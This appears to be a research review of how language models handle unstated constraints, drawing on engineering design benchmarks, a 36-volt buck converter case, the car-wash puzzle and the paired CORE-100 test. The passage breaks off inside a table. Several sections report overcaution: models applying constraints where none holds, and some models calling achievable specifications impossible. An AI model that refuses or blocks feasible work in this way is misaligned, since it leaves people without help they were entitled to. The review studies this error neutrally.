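Adding up points can also hide a fatal mistake. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) avoids this by giving zero to any answer that fails a core criterion. Its 223 tasks come from professional work such as acquisitions and clinical pharmacy, and in each a wrong analysis looks plausible. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the core criteria on 27.9 percent of the tasks. Answers that failed still met about half of the secondary criteria, so a simple total would have given them respectable scores.

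### Results from newer models

Current models struggle with realistic engineering work. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 85 jobs in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. Practising engineers wrote 44 of these jobs from start to finish. Each of the 44 had about 63 project files and a rubric of yes-or-no items, which a language model used to mark the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 53.1 percent on those 44 jobs and 50.6 percent overall.

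For most of the other 41 jobs, Han and colleagues also recorded whether each part of a design met every "hard" constraint, meaning one concerning safety or feasibility. Opus 5.5 satisfied 91 percent of all constraints on average, but only 41.3 percent of the parts met every hard one. The instructions named the governing documents and the model had to find the rules in them, so the constraints were not strictly unstated. Models that miss requirements written in the files probably also miss some that are not written down.

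Models appear more capable on short questions. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) reports near-expert performance from leading models, including GPT-5, across nine fields of engineering and seven types of question, though much smaller models did far worse. Han and colleagues mention that leading models now exceed 80 percent on Level 2 of *EngiBench*, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had already done so in the original tests. There seem to be no published scores for current models on Level 3 or on Heesch and colleagues' questions.

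Yang and Wang's experiment comes closest to updating the findings on absurd designs. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, whereas the older Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Haiku 4.5 only 2. The number rejected also depended on the answers allowed. In one comparison, Opus 5 rejected 12 problems when its alternative to "solved" was "cannot solve", and all 30 when it could answer "flawed" and name the defect. However, the impossible problems contradict the laws of mechanics, which a model can discover by calculating. The best current models might still accept an overpowered motor, since it breaks no such law and only wastes money.

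### Knowing the fact and using it

A low mark doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) attributes 55 to 67 percent of failures on its design tasks to missing knowledge and violated constraints combined, so that figure doesn't distinguish the two either. Researchers could distinguish them by asking the same model for the fact and, in a separate conversation, for a design that depends on it. The studies closest to this test are outside engineering.

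According to Maloo, models correctly explain the concept behind a *KWBench* task when asked directly, but fail to apply it when nobody mentions it. For example, they can explain that an offer can reveal what a buyer privately believes. But given an acquisition offer that expires in 48 hours, they calculate the company's value without addressing why the buyer is in a hurry.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) measures the gap more directly, in simulated tasks of finding and fetching objects. One system, called JEV, made 183 wrong decisions. In 78 percent of these cases it answered every question about the relevant facts correctly when asked separately, and in 37 percent it also named the right immediate goal. Supplying facts could even lower accuracy. When one needed object was in view and another was still missing, giving a model called Gemma a list of places not yet searched cut its accuracy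 from 66 to 34 percent, because it searched for the missing object instead of fetching the visible one.

*KLEAR* (2026), a set of questions in Korean, keeps the required knowledge the same while making it harder to apply. For three Korean models, the share of failures that came from misapplying the knowledge rose from 37 percent on the easiest questions to 77 percent on the hardest. Even when given the knowledge, the eight models tested got 6 to 37 percent of the hardest questions wrong.

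The gap may be closing for the strongest models. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which tested agents in the game Minecraft, found that leading models were rapidly getting better at applying knowledge. Their larger remaining weakness was identifying which knowledge they needed. If engineering follows the same pattern, a current model that overlooks DC bias loss could probably describe and calculate the effect, but doesn't recognize that it matters in that circuit.

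## Complete designs checked by rules, simulation and datasheets

A model asked for a complete design isn't told which constraint to remember, and its parts list shows whether it did. Checking these designs by hand is slow, so researchers mostly use programs that test the connections, simulate the circuit or compare each part with its datasheet. These checks detect different faults, and some can't detect a missed constraint such as DC bias loss.

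### 10-volt capacitors in a 36-volt converter

*From Natural Language to Real Schematics* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, gives the clearest example of a model missing an unstated constraint. The team asked Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus to design a buck converter, the usual type of switching converter for lowering a voltage. The one-line specification gave an input of 24 to 36 V, an output of 12 V at 2 A, a switching frequency of 80 kHz and a limit of 5 percent on ripple, the small variation that switching leaves on the output. It did not mention voltage ratings, and the model chose capacitors rated for only 10 V for both the input and the output.

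The input capacitor would be exposed to up to 3.6 times its rated voltage, and Su and colleagues expect such parts to break down immediately. A part's voltage rating must exceed its working voltage, which is about the most basic constraint in electronics that a model could infer.

The team set a second task, a converter from 48 V to 24 V in which a transformer separates the input from the output. They checked the chosen parts against distributors' records and manufacturers' datasheets. They also ran each netlist (a list of the circuit's parts and how their pins connect) through a SPICE simulator, which calculates the circuit's voltages and currents over time. The table compares the model with the team's own automated workflow.

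| Check, over both tasks | Qwen3.5-plus alone | Team's workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Part positions with a verified part | 4 of 18 | 70 of 71 |
| Parts whose listed value matches the intended value | 0 of 7 | 43 of 44 |
| Required ratings and parameters with evidence | 4 of 53 | 162 of 167 |
| Designs with a complete power path | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Designs that ran in the simulator | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
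| Designs that met the electrical specification | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The capacitors were one of several faults. The controller chip the model chose accepts at most 28 V and switches at a fixed 570 kHz, so it suits neither the 36 V input nor the 80 kHz design. The netlist connected the positive input terminal only to the input capacitor, so power could not reach the switch. The model also invented a label for the transformer in the second design instead of giving a part number.

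The model may have chosen 10 V capacitors because it ignored the voltage, or because it recalled the wrong ratings for those part numbers. Another mistake suggests a recall error, since the model named a 10 Ω resistor for an intended resistance of 10 mΩ. If the capacitor error had the same cause, the model had inferred the constraint and lacked only the catalogue data, which it could have looked up. Su and colleagues could have tested this by asking the model what voltage rating the input capacitor needed.

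The team tested one model once on each of two tasks. They gave it no tools and switched off its reasoning mode, so it had to answer without first working through the problem. Few engineers would rely on a model used that way, and one that reasoned first or opened a datasheet might well have noticed the 10 V rating. The result shows that a 2026 model can miss a very basic constraint, but not how often this happens.

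### Derating written into a program

The team's own workflow leaves much less to the language model. By default, ordinary program code reads the request, calculates the component values from standard equations, and then applies fixed derating rules. A part's voltage rating must be at least 1.2 times the peak voltage across it, and the current rating of a transistor, inductor or diode must be at least 1.25 times the current it carries. For a 36 V input, the voltage rule requires a rating of at least 43.2 V.

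The workflow then searches parts catalogues for components that satisfy these rules. The language model helps interpret datasheets, but the program accepts a reading only if it finds support for it in the original document. Next, the workflow simulates the converter, records the highest voltage and current at each part, and replaces any part whose rating is too low.

The workflow's good results therefore don't show that a language model can infer derating. The programmers supplied that constraint when they wrote the rules.

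The rules also set a minimum rating but no maximum. For the 36 V converter, the workflow chose a transistor and an input capacitor both rated for 600 V, nearly 14 times the required minimum. It put a 200 V capacitor on the 12 V output. Su and colleagues describe these choices as safe for a prototype but conservative, and explain that the search doesn't try to minimise cost, size or energy loss. A transistor made for 60 or 100 V would usually be smaller and cheaper for the same resistance. This is similar to over-application, except that the rule does apply here and only the margin is excessive. Checks that test only for safety won't penalise it. Han and colleagues give a similar example from building work, where two wiring plans can both meet every code requirement even though one costs over 20 percent more to install.

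The derating rules also don't cover the capacitance a capacitor loses under DC bias. The workflow accepts a capacitor if its nominal value is within 25 percent of the calculated one and its ratings are high enough. Those rules would allow a ceramic capacitor rated for 16 V on the 12 V output, even if it lost most of its capacitance there. The workflow chose an electrolytic capacitor, which has very little of this loss, but none of the published rules favors that type over ceramics.

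### Three hundred circuit boards

*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, March 2026) is a much larger test, built from 300 circuit boards shared on GitHub and OSHWLab. The boards cover eight areas, including cars, healthcare and consumer electronics. For each board, a model received a description of what it should do and a set of datasheets, and had to produce a complete netlist.

The researchers divided the work into four steps. The model split the board into modules, such as power supply and communication, assigned components to each, wrote a netlist for each module, and then joined the netlists into one for the whole board.

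Two programs checked the result. The first, a static check, compared the connections with rules written for that board, such as which pins must be connected for two chips to exchange data. The second simulated the circuit. Experts had built a correct version of the circuit and a test program for it. The voltages and currents in the model's version had to stay within preset limits.

| Model | Static checks passed | Simulation checks passed | Whole design correct |
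|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.73% | 67.92% | 8.15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.17% | 57.92% | 6.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.30% | 60.00% | 5.16% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 74.78% | 54.17% | 5.12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 69.59% | 60.21% | 5.03% |
| Grok-4 | 63.46% | 51.67% | 4.40% |
| Average | 71.84% | 58.65% | 5.74% |

The first two columns probably count individual checks rather than whole boards. If 77.73 percent of Sonnet 4.5's boards had passed the static check and 67.92 percent the simulation, at least 45 percent would have passed both. The last column is lower than that, so the first two can't be shares of whole boards unless the last requires more than passing both checks. A board can pass most of its checks and still be useless, because one wrong power connection can destroy it.

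Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models lack "physical intuition", but their error analysis mostly describes other problems. The models were very accurate with pins that have familiar names, such as the standard labels for data lines. They made mistakes with pins that can serve several functions and with chips that have several ground pins, all of which need connecting. The researchers also blame long inputs, since a board's components can have hundreds or thousands of pins in total. However, only 27 of the 300 boards in their collection have more than 150 pins, so pin count alone can't explain why more than nine in ten designs failed. The researchers give examples of errors but don't count them.

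One example is a soldering station in which a microcontroller switches a 24 V heater through a transistor. The model connected the transistor's control terminal to another transistor in one module and directly to the microcontroller in the next. The conflict disappeared when the researchers made the model first trace the signal from part to part. The model could evidently work out each part's role but had not kept its modules consistent. An engineer who understood the physics could make the same mistake in a long netlist.

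The verdict is fairer if "physical" has the broad meaning that Qiu and colleagues give it, which includes the limit that a pin can serve only one function at a time. But their results don't show whether models overlook heat, tolerance or DC bias loss. The test was poorly suited to showing this because the researchers condensed the datasheets mainly to component descriptions and pin definitions, and only about 4 percent of the datasheets covered discrete parts.

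The fall from 72 percent on static checks to 59 percent in simulation isn't good evidence of weak physical understanding either, because the two stages test different things and the simulation checks may be harder to pass. At one point Qiu and colleagues write that most models scored higher in simulation than on the static checks, but their tables show lower averages in simulation for all six models. Simulation scores were higher in only 10 of the 48 combinations of model and application area. They explain the supposed advantage by suggesting that models make connections that work electrically but break rigid rules. That may be true of some boards, since a circuit can have more than one good design, but the averages don't support it as a general pattern.

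*CAPER* (Roy, 2026) tested more directly whether a model can combine facts about a circuit. The model was CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, and it was given netlists of feedback loops with 12 stages, some of which invert the signal. The feedback is negative if an odd number of stages invert. Standard fine-tuning, meaning extra training on examples, left the model at 50.6 percent accuracy, no better than guessing. Stating in the prompt whether each stage inverts didn't help, so the model lacked a way to combine the facts. However, telling whether a count is odd is only a small part of what engineers mean by physical intuition.

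### Stated limits and missing knowledge

*Toward Engineering AGI* introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields, including robotics, structures, operating systems and analog chips. Each task has its own scoring program. If the task is to design a temperature controller for a tank, for instance, the program simulates the tank and measures how quickly and steadily the controller brings it to the right temperature. A design receives a score out of 100 and a separate pass or fail.

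The best model, o3, passed 34 percent of the time. No model passed any of the five analog chip tasks. When the researchers gave models their scores and error logs and let them retry, o3's pass rate on a subset of 71 tasks rose to almost 60 percent after ten rounds, but the analog chip designs still failed.

The researchers then labelled the errors in failed answers from three models by hand. Two of the models gave these results:

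| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Breaking a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Reusing a textbook solution that doesn't fit | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Inventing facts or parameters | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Miscalculating | 6.2% | 7.0% |

The second row covers only limits that the task explicitly gave, such as a maximum budget. Exceeding a stated budget is a serious failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't show whether a model infers unstated constraints.

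The "missing knowledge" category could include some failures to infer unstated constraints. It would cover a model that had never learned about DC bias loss, but also one that used the wrong equation for a beam. "Reusing a textbook solution" may be the closest match, since the designer who puts one 22 µF capacitor on the 5-volt supply makes that kind of mistake. That category accounts for a small share of the errors, and whoever applies it has to judge from the answer why the model went wrong.

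EngDesign also contains few unstated constraints, because its reviewers required every task description to be clear, complete and self-contained. A language model screened the drafts for missing information, which the contributors then added. This makes the scoring fairer, but it removes most opportunities to test whether a model can infer missing constraints itself.

### Faults that a simulation of ideal parts misses

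In a basic SPICE netlist, a capacitor is a name, two connection points and a value. The simulator calculates the current through it as

current = capacitance × rate of change of voltage

and uses the same capacitance at every voltage. A 22 µF capacitor therefore remains 22 µF with 5 V across it, and the simulation would pass the 5-volt supply with a single one at its output, although the real part would probably fall short of 10 µF.

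It would also pass a design with two such capacitors, so the result can't distinguish a model that allowed for DC bias loss from one that did not. If the score also rewards low cost or a small board, the design that doesn't allow for the loss scores higher.

An ideal capacitor has no maximum voltage either, so a basic simulation would have accepted Qwen3.5-plus's 10 V capacitors on the 36 V input if the model had connected its converter correctly. Only the comparison with datasheets revealed the mistake. Su and colleagues also ran their simulations at a fixed 27 °C, so a simulated linear regulator would stay at that temperature even while dissipating 3.5 W.

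| Fault | Connection rules | Simulation with ideal parts | Comparison with datasheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path from the input to the switch | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| 10 V capacitor on a 36 V input | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 22 µF capacitor that provides 8.8 µF at 5 V | Missed | Missed | Detected only if the check uses the bias curve |
| Linear regulator that would reach 200 °C | Missed | Shows the power but not the temperature | Detected only if the check calculates the temperature |

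Researchers can add limits to a simulation. Qiu and colleagues' test programs, for example, monitor voltages and currents at chosen points. But a test can only detect violations of the constraints that its writers thought to include.

More realistic part models would help, though even a manufacturer's model can overstate capacitance. The simulation must also measure something that the lost capacitance affects. The Tsinghua converter shows why this matters. If the capacitor's own resistance is ignored, the ripple on the output is

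ripple = current swing / (8 × switching frequency × capacitance)

By the team's sizing equations, the current in the inductor swings by 0.6 A at an input of 36 V. Suppose the designer used a 22 µF ceramic capacitor at the output. The expected ripple would be

0.6 A / (8 × 80,000 Hz × 22 µF) = 43 mV

If the capacitor kept only 4 µF at 12 V, like the Texas Instruments input capacitor described earlier, the ripple would rise to 234 mV. The specification allows 600 mV, so the design would still pass even if the simulation modelled the capacitor perfectly. However, the loss of capacitance could make the control loop unstable or let the output sag when the load suddenly draws more current. Su and colleagues' simulation could not show either problem because it drove the switch with fixed timing, left out the control loop and measured only steady operation.

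Repeating a simulation under different conditions finds some of the faults that a single run misses. Roy examined 90 comparator latches, small circuits that determine which of two voltages is higher, written by a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama-7B. All 90 worked in simulation with typical transistors at 1.8 V and 27 °C. When Roy varied the manufacturing process, supply voltage, temperature and matching between transistors, 11 of them failed. One had input transistors 12 and 6 µm wide where both should have been 10 µm, and it failed only at low voltage and high temperature. A current model might do much better.

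Other faults take time to appear. *PowerFix* (2026), a paper on repairing converter designs, describes a capacitor that carries more ripple current than it safely can. The converter may work normally at first while the current heats the capacitor and speeds up its ageing. Su and colleagues simulated the first 8 milliseconds of their buck converter's operation, a period far too short to reveal wear.

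According to *pcbGPT* (2026), which presents a system for drawing circuit schematics, boards that combine microcontrollers, sensors and power supplies often lack simulation models, so engineers depend more on each component's limits and on experience. Connection checks don't make up for the missing simulations. *PCBRouteAgent* (2026) found that automatic routing could complete every connection on a board and still mishandle differential pairs, which are two tracks that together carry one signal and must be laid out together.

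A failed design doesn't prove that the model overlooked a constraint, either. Both of Qwen3.5-plus's designs failed to run in the simulator because of faulty wiring, not capacitor ratings. If the model had wired the circuits correctly, its simulation score would have risen even though the dangerous capacitors remained. Pass rates can therefore make models look worse or better at inferring constraints than they are.

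### Results from late 2026

The strongest models now do very well on some circuits when the request states every constraint. In *CRAFT*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) asked three Claude models to choose transistor sizes for four analog circuits. The largest circuit had 37 transistors, 53 values to choose and 20 performance targets. The request also stated the safety margins, such as keeping nearly every transistor within its normal amplifying range with at least 50 mV to spare. The models could look up how transistors of different sizes behave and calculate the state of the whole circuit. Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in all 20 runs, compared with 13 for Opus 5 and 4 for Sonnet 5.

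The improvement is probably real, although these tasks differ from EngDesign's analog chip tasks, on which every model scored zero in 2025. But it is an improvement in meeting stated constraints. Park and colleagues verified the designs with typical transistors at 25 °C. A chip designer would normally also check other temperatures and manufacturing variations before production. The request didn't include these checks, and Park and colleagues didn't test whether the designs would pass them.

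*AnalogPortBench* (2026) asks models to adapt analog circuits to a different manufacturing process. Opus 5.5 passed 93 percent of the easiest tasks on the simplest circuits, but no more than 22 percent on either of the two harder groups of circuits. Some tasks had specifications that no design could meet, and skill at design evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice such flaws. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best GPT model at adapting circuits but rarely reported that a specification was impossible. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, run at low effort, often reported that specifications were impossible, including ones that were achievable.

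*SimuVerity* (2026) tested six agents on building models in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems and other machinery. About 69 percent of the attempts produced a model that ran, but only 48 percent produced one that qualified as a sound engineering implementation. The average score for coping with the full range of operating conditions was 27.7 out of 100, among the lowest, compared with 38.5 for the quality of the output. Unstated constraints often come from the operating range. However, these averages include weak models and count every attempt that failed the earlier checks as zero.

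Results also vary between attempts by the same model. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 54.6 percent, and also led in physical engineering. Taking its best attempt out of eight at each task would raise its average to 68.3 percent. To get that improvement, an engineer would have to run each task eight times and have a reliable way to identify the best design.

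Feedback makes it harder to tell what a model inferred. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) set 16 open-ended tasks, mostly involving chips that guide and switch light. Programs checked each design's geometry, connections and heat for faults, with about 50 checks for some circuits, and then measured its performance. GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 tasks, Opus 5.5 for 15 and GPT-6.1 Sol for 14, but each model met the performance targets on only two.

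These models evidently had more trouble reaching good performance than satisfying the checked constraints. But they could test trial designs and receive error reports before submitting a final design, and GPT-6 Astra received reports on 148 of them. Its perfect record shows that it can correct violations once a program reports them, which is much easier than foreseeing them.

Momeni and colleagues also used a language model to review how the agents worked. On one task, Gemini 4 Argon calibrated a heater in isolation and treated the result as exact, although the 30 heat sources on the chip warm one another. GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, found a sign error in its own work and calculated the correction, but kept using the uncorrected version. The records don't show whether either mistake changed the final score.

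## Paired experiments that remove the hidden constraint

A bad circuit design can have many causes, so it rarely shows whether the model overlooked an unstated constraint. Researchers can better isolate this cause by asking two nearly identical questions, with the constraint applying in only one. A model that takes the constraint into account should answer them differently. The best experiments of this kind use everyday errands instead of circuits, and they began with a puzzle about washing a car.

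### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user who wanted to wash his car asked four AI systems whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to Jo, all four told him to walk. The unstated constraint, which anyone who knows what a car wash is can infer, is that the car has to be at the car wash.

The question spread quickly. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain why, using Opper, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. On a single try, 11 correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok-4, were right every time, 15 were sometimes right, and 33 were never right.

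Some right answers came from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on its first try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It repeated this argument in the next ten runs but recommended walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking even though its answer mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in.

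Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 percent chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. But more than a quarter of the people chose to walk, so the puzzle may not be clear enough to have one right answer. It leaves out where the car is, and someone might walk over first to check the queue. IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some social media users blamed the testers for supplying too little information.

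That objection may explain some of the human answers, but it doesn't explain the models' answers well. The models that chose walking argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, not that the car was already there. Other users thought a model should ask what the person meant, but Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, replied that this "would get annoying really quickly". His colleague Marina Danilevsky added that the puzzle no longer works as a test, because models have since learned the answer from Reddit. A current model that says "drive" may be remembering the puzzle.

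### Why a test needs both versions

Questions like this one offer a tempting shortcut and an option that respects the hidden constraint. If the constraint applies in every question, the shortcut is always wrong, and a program that never picks it gets full marks without reading the problem.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two versions of each question. The constraint applies in the Active version, and a small edit lifts it in the Removed version, so the shortcut becomes the better choice. In the car wash question, the edit might say that the car is already parked at the car wash.

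Let pA be the share of Active answers that choose the constraint-respecting option, and pR the share of Removed answers that choose that same option. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

Li and colleagues also convert selectivity into a balanced accuracy, SBA:

SBA = (1 + S) / 2 = [pA + (1 − pR)] / 2

The second form shows that SBA is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions. A model that always chooses the cautious option has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its SBA is 0.5. A model that chooses at random gets the same selectivity and SBA.

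The formulas also show how far a test with only Active questions misjudges a model. Let OA be the rate of over-application, which equals pR, and UA the rate of missed constraints, which equals 1 − pA. Then

pA − SBA = pA − (1 + pA − pR) / 2 = (pA + pR − 1) / 2 = (OA − UA) / 2

Accuracy on Active questions alone therefore overstates the performance of any model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them, and understates the performance of any model that does the reverse. For example, GPT-5.4 over-applied constraints in 30.6 percent of Removed answers and missed them in 8.4 percent of Active ones. Its Active accuracy was 0.916, 0.111 higher than its SBA.

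### What changes with distance

Li and colleagues also examined how the distance affects the answer. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these reveal the probability of each possible next word. Their decision score was

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of 0 means the model assigns the two answers equal probability. Qwen3.5-27B averaged +2.2 on the car-wash question, or odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of walking.

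The team varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. A model that fully applied the constraint would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, so its preference for walking would plot as a flat curve below zero. None of the seven models produced a flat curve. Their preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for the coffee shop, and the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

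The constraint shifted the whole curve towards driving. Qwen3-32B switched from walking to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so needing to wash the car affected the answer in much the same way as a longer trip would.

A model can also favour the right answer while its score varies with distance, which should not matter. GPT-OSS-120B's score varied this way, although it favoured driving to the car wash even at 10 metres, and for all six phrasings of the question at the standard 100 metres. In Wunderlich's test, however, it chose driving only once in ten runs. Li and colleagues read the probabilities of two words without letting the model write anything, while Wunderlich asked for a choice and a reason, so the result evidently depends heavily on the method.

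Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a petrol station and a tyre shop, and got curves of the same shape. The tyre shop is a weaker test because the expected answer is to drive there on a flat tyre, which they list elsewhere as an error.

Models did better on some other constraints. When the errand was to bring home a large purchase, four of six models chose the workable option at every distance. Five of six also rejected a business that couldn't provide the service, however cheap it was. Price or distance still affected these models' scores, but the constraint shifted the scores enough to keep their answers correct.

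### Five hundred questions and a hundred careful pairs

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts, to test more constraints. It includes 142 basic questions in which a hidden constraint applies. Fourteen models answered each question ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also judged all the answers.

| Type of constraint | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
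| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| All 142 questions | | 84.2% |

Models got only 69.3 percent of the questions right in all ten attempts. Accuracy also rose as the distracting detail weakened. On 19 scenarios that the team wrote with strong, medium and weak versions of the same distraction, accuracy was 70.0, 76.1 and 84.3 percent, respectively.

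The 500 prompts also include versions without the constraint, but these versions change too many other things. In one, the person's goal changes from washing a car to picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The paired questions also differ in length by about ten words on average, so a different answer could have many causes besides the missing constraint.

For that reason the team built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios with much more closely matched pairs. The Active and Removed versions of each scenario have the same goal and the same two options, and they differ by a single edit that changes the length by at most two words. Claude drafted the texts, and human raters decided the right answers. Five raters answered each version, and at least four had to prefer the constraint-respecting option in the Active version and the shortcut in the Removed one. No rater saw two versions of a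 scenario in the same round. Two auditors then checked that only the intended fact had changed.

This process eliminated 41 of 141 candidates. Some relied on constraints that don't always hold. For example, many jewellers do replace watch batteries, and household bleach can treat a swimming pool. Fifteen more failed validation even after a rewrite. The car-wash scenario was apparently one of them, since its identifier from the larger set is on the list. That gives some support to people who found the original puzzle unclear.

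Ten models answered every version seven times in July 2026. The table shows their results, with selectivity and SBA calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | pA | pR | S | SBA | Rank by pA | Rank by SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.922 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
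| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.898 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.826 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 10 | 10 |

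Scoring only the active questions, where the constraint applies, would have raised all ten models' scores by 0.04 to 0.11 and ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, because it never missed a constraint. But Opus also followed constraints in 18 percent of the answers where they didn't apply, and it ranks fourth when both versions count. DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. The differences among the top five are small, so their exact order matters less than the finding that even the most careful models over-apply constraints.

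The raters weren't perfectly selective either. Their answers during validation give a selectivity of 0.867, about the same as the two DeepSeek models. That figure is only a rough reference, since the same ratings determined which scenarios were kept.

Over-application is also a milder error in these scenarios than in many others. Someone who drives five minutes to fetch a gift card still gets it, whereas someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. The right answers to the Removed questions are what a large majority prefers, so a model's wrong answer may reflect a different preference rather than a mistaken assumption that the constraint applies. This makes errors on Removed questions harder to interpret than errors on Active questions.

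Most of those errors involve presence. The ten models respected presence constraints in 73 percent of Active answers, compared with 92 percent or more for each of the other types. GPT-5.4 respected only 47 percent of presence constraints but 100 percent of all the others. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving an average of 46 percent of the time. Over-application was similar for all five types of constraint, at 19 to 28 percent.

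GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence constraints, but it also over-applied constraints more than any model except Llama 4 Scout, so a general lean towards caution can't explain its results. Its reasoning setting might explain part of them, because the team ran each model at its provider's default level and didn't test whether more reasoning would help. Hay says that the models that fail the car-wash puzzle are usually small or have reasoning switched off.

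Li and colleagues also wrote a version of each scenario that states the constraint, and another that adds a clause of similar length without stating it. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the other clause did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. Models that rarely missed constraints gained little. The other clause made almost no difference, so the gains came from the information rather than the added length. The weaker models could evidently use the constraint when it was stated, but didn't always infer it.

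### Prompts that seem to help

If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, a better prompt might fix the problem. Jo's experiment on the car-wash question gave the most encouraging result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 attempts without special instructions, but succeeded in 17 of 20 when told to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order.

Whether the model succeeded seems to have depended on how it described the task. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful answers, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

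But Jo tested only one question on one model and didn't include a version in which walking was right, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction made the model better at noticing the constraint or only more inclined to say "drive". The 17 answers favour the first explanation because they name the car, but the model might still have said "drive" if the errand had been to buy a gift card.

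The improvement also depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the same instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a ten-line prompt, the model was right in all 100 attempts. In an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. In one informal trial, the model began by recommending walking, worked through the four steps, found that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

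Jo concludes that the longer prompt made the model commit to an answer before it had reasoned. That is plausible, but the two prompts differ in many other ways. For example, the longer one asks the model to answer as a job candidate. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the four-step instruction, so the instruction might not have contributed to the model's perfect score.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a much larger set of 1,145 questions. Each question asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that encourage calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and refusing to go along with it 54.8 percent of the time. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but helped anyway in 44 percent of its answers, more often than it refused. The team had selected questions that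 made a strong model fail, so these rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

Wu and colleagues then took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but helped anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90 percent of the new answers were correct, so the models had the knowledge. Two models also avoided many more of the traps when told to check first whether a task was feasible. But every question in the set contains a trap, so a model that had started to reject sensible requests would have shown the same improvement.

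Li and colleagues looked for that side effect by testing three prompts, chosen in advance, on four models, which gave twelve comparisons. In the first prompt they told the model to think step by step, in the second to list the conditions that the goal requires, and in the third to break the goal into steps and resources. In a fourth, they told it to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. They analysed this prompt separately because it comes close to revealing what the pairs test.

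Only one of the twelve planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement in selectivity after correction for multiple comparisons. The table lists it first, followed by three cases in which a prompt did harm.

| Prompt | Model | Change in pA | Change in pR | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the goal into steps | DeepSeek R1 | +0.033 | −0.009 | +0.041 |
| List the conditions | GPT-5.4 | +0.004 | +0.049 | −0.044 |
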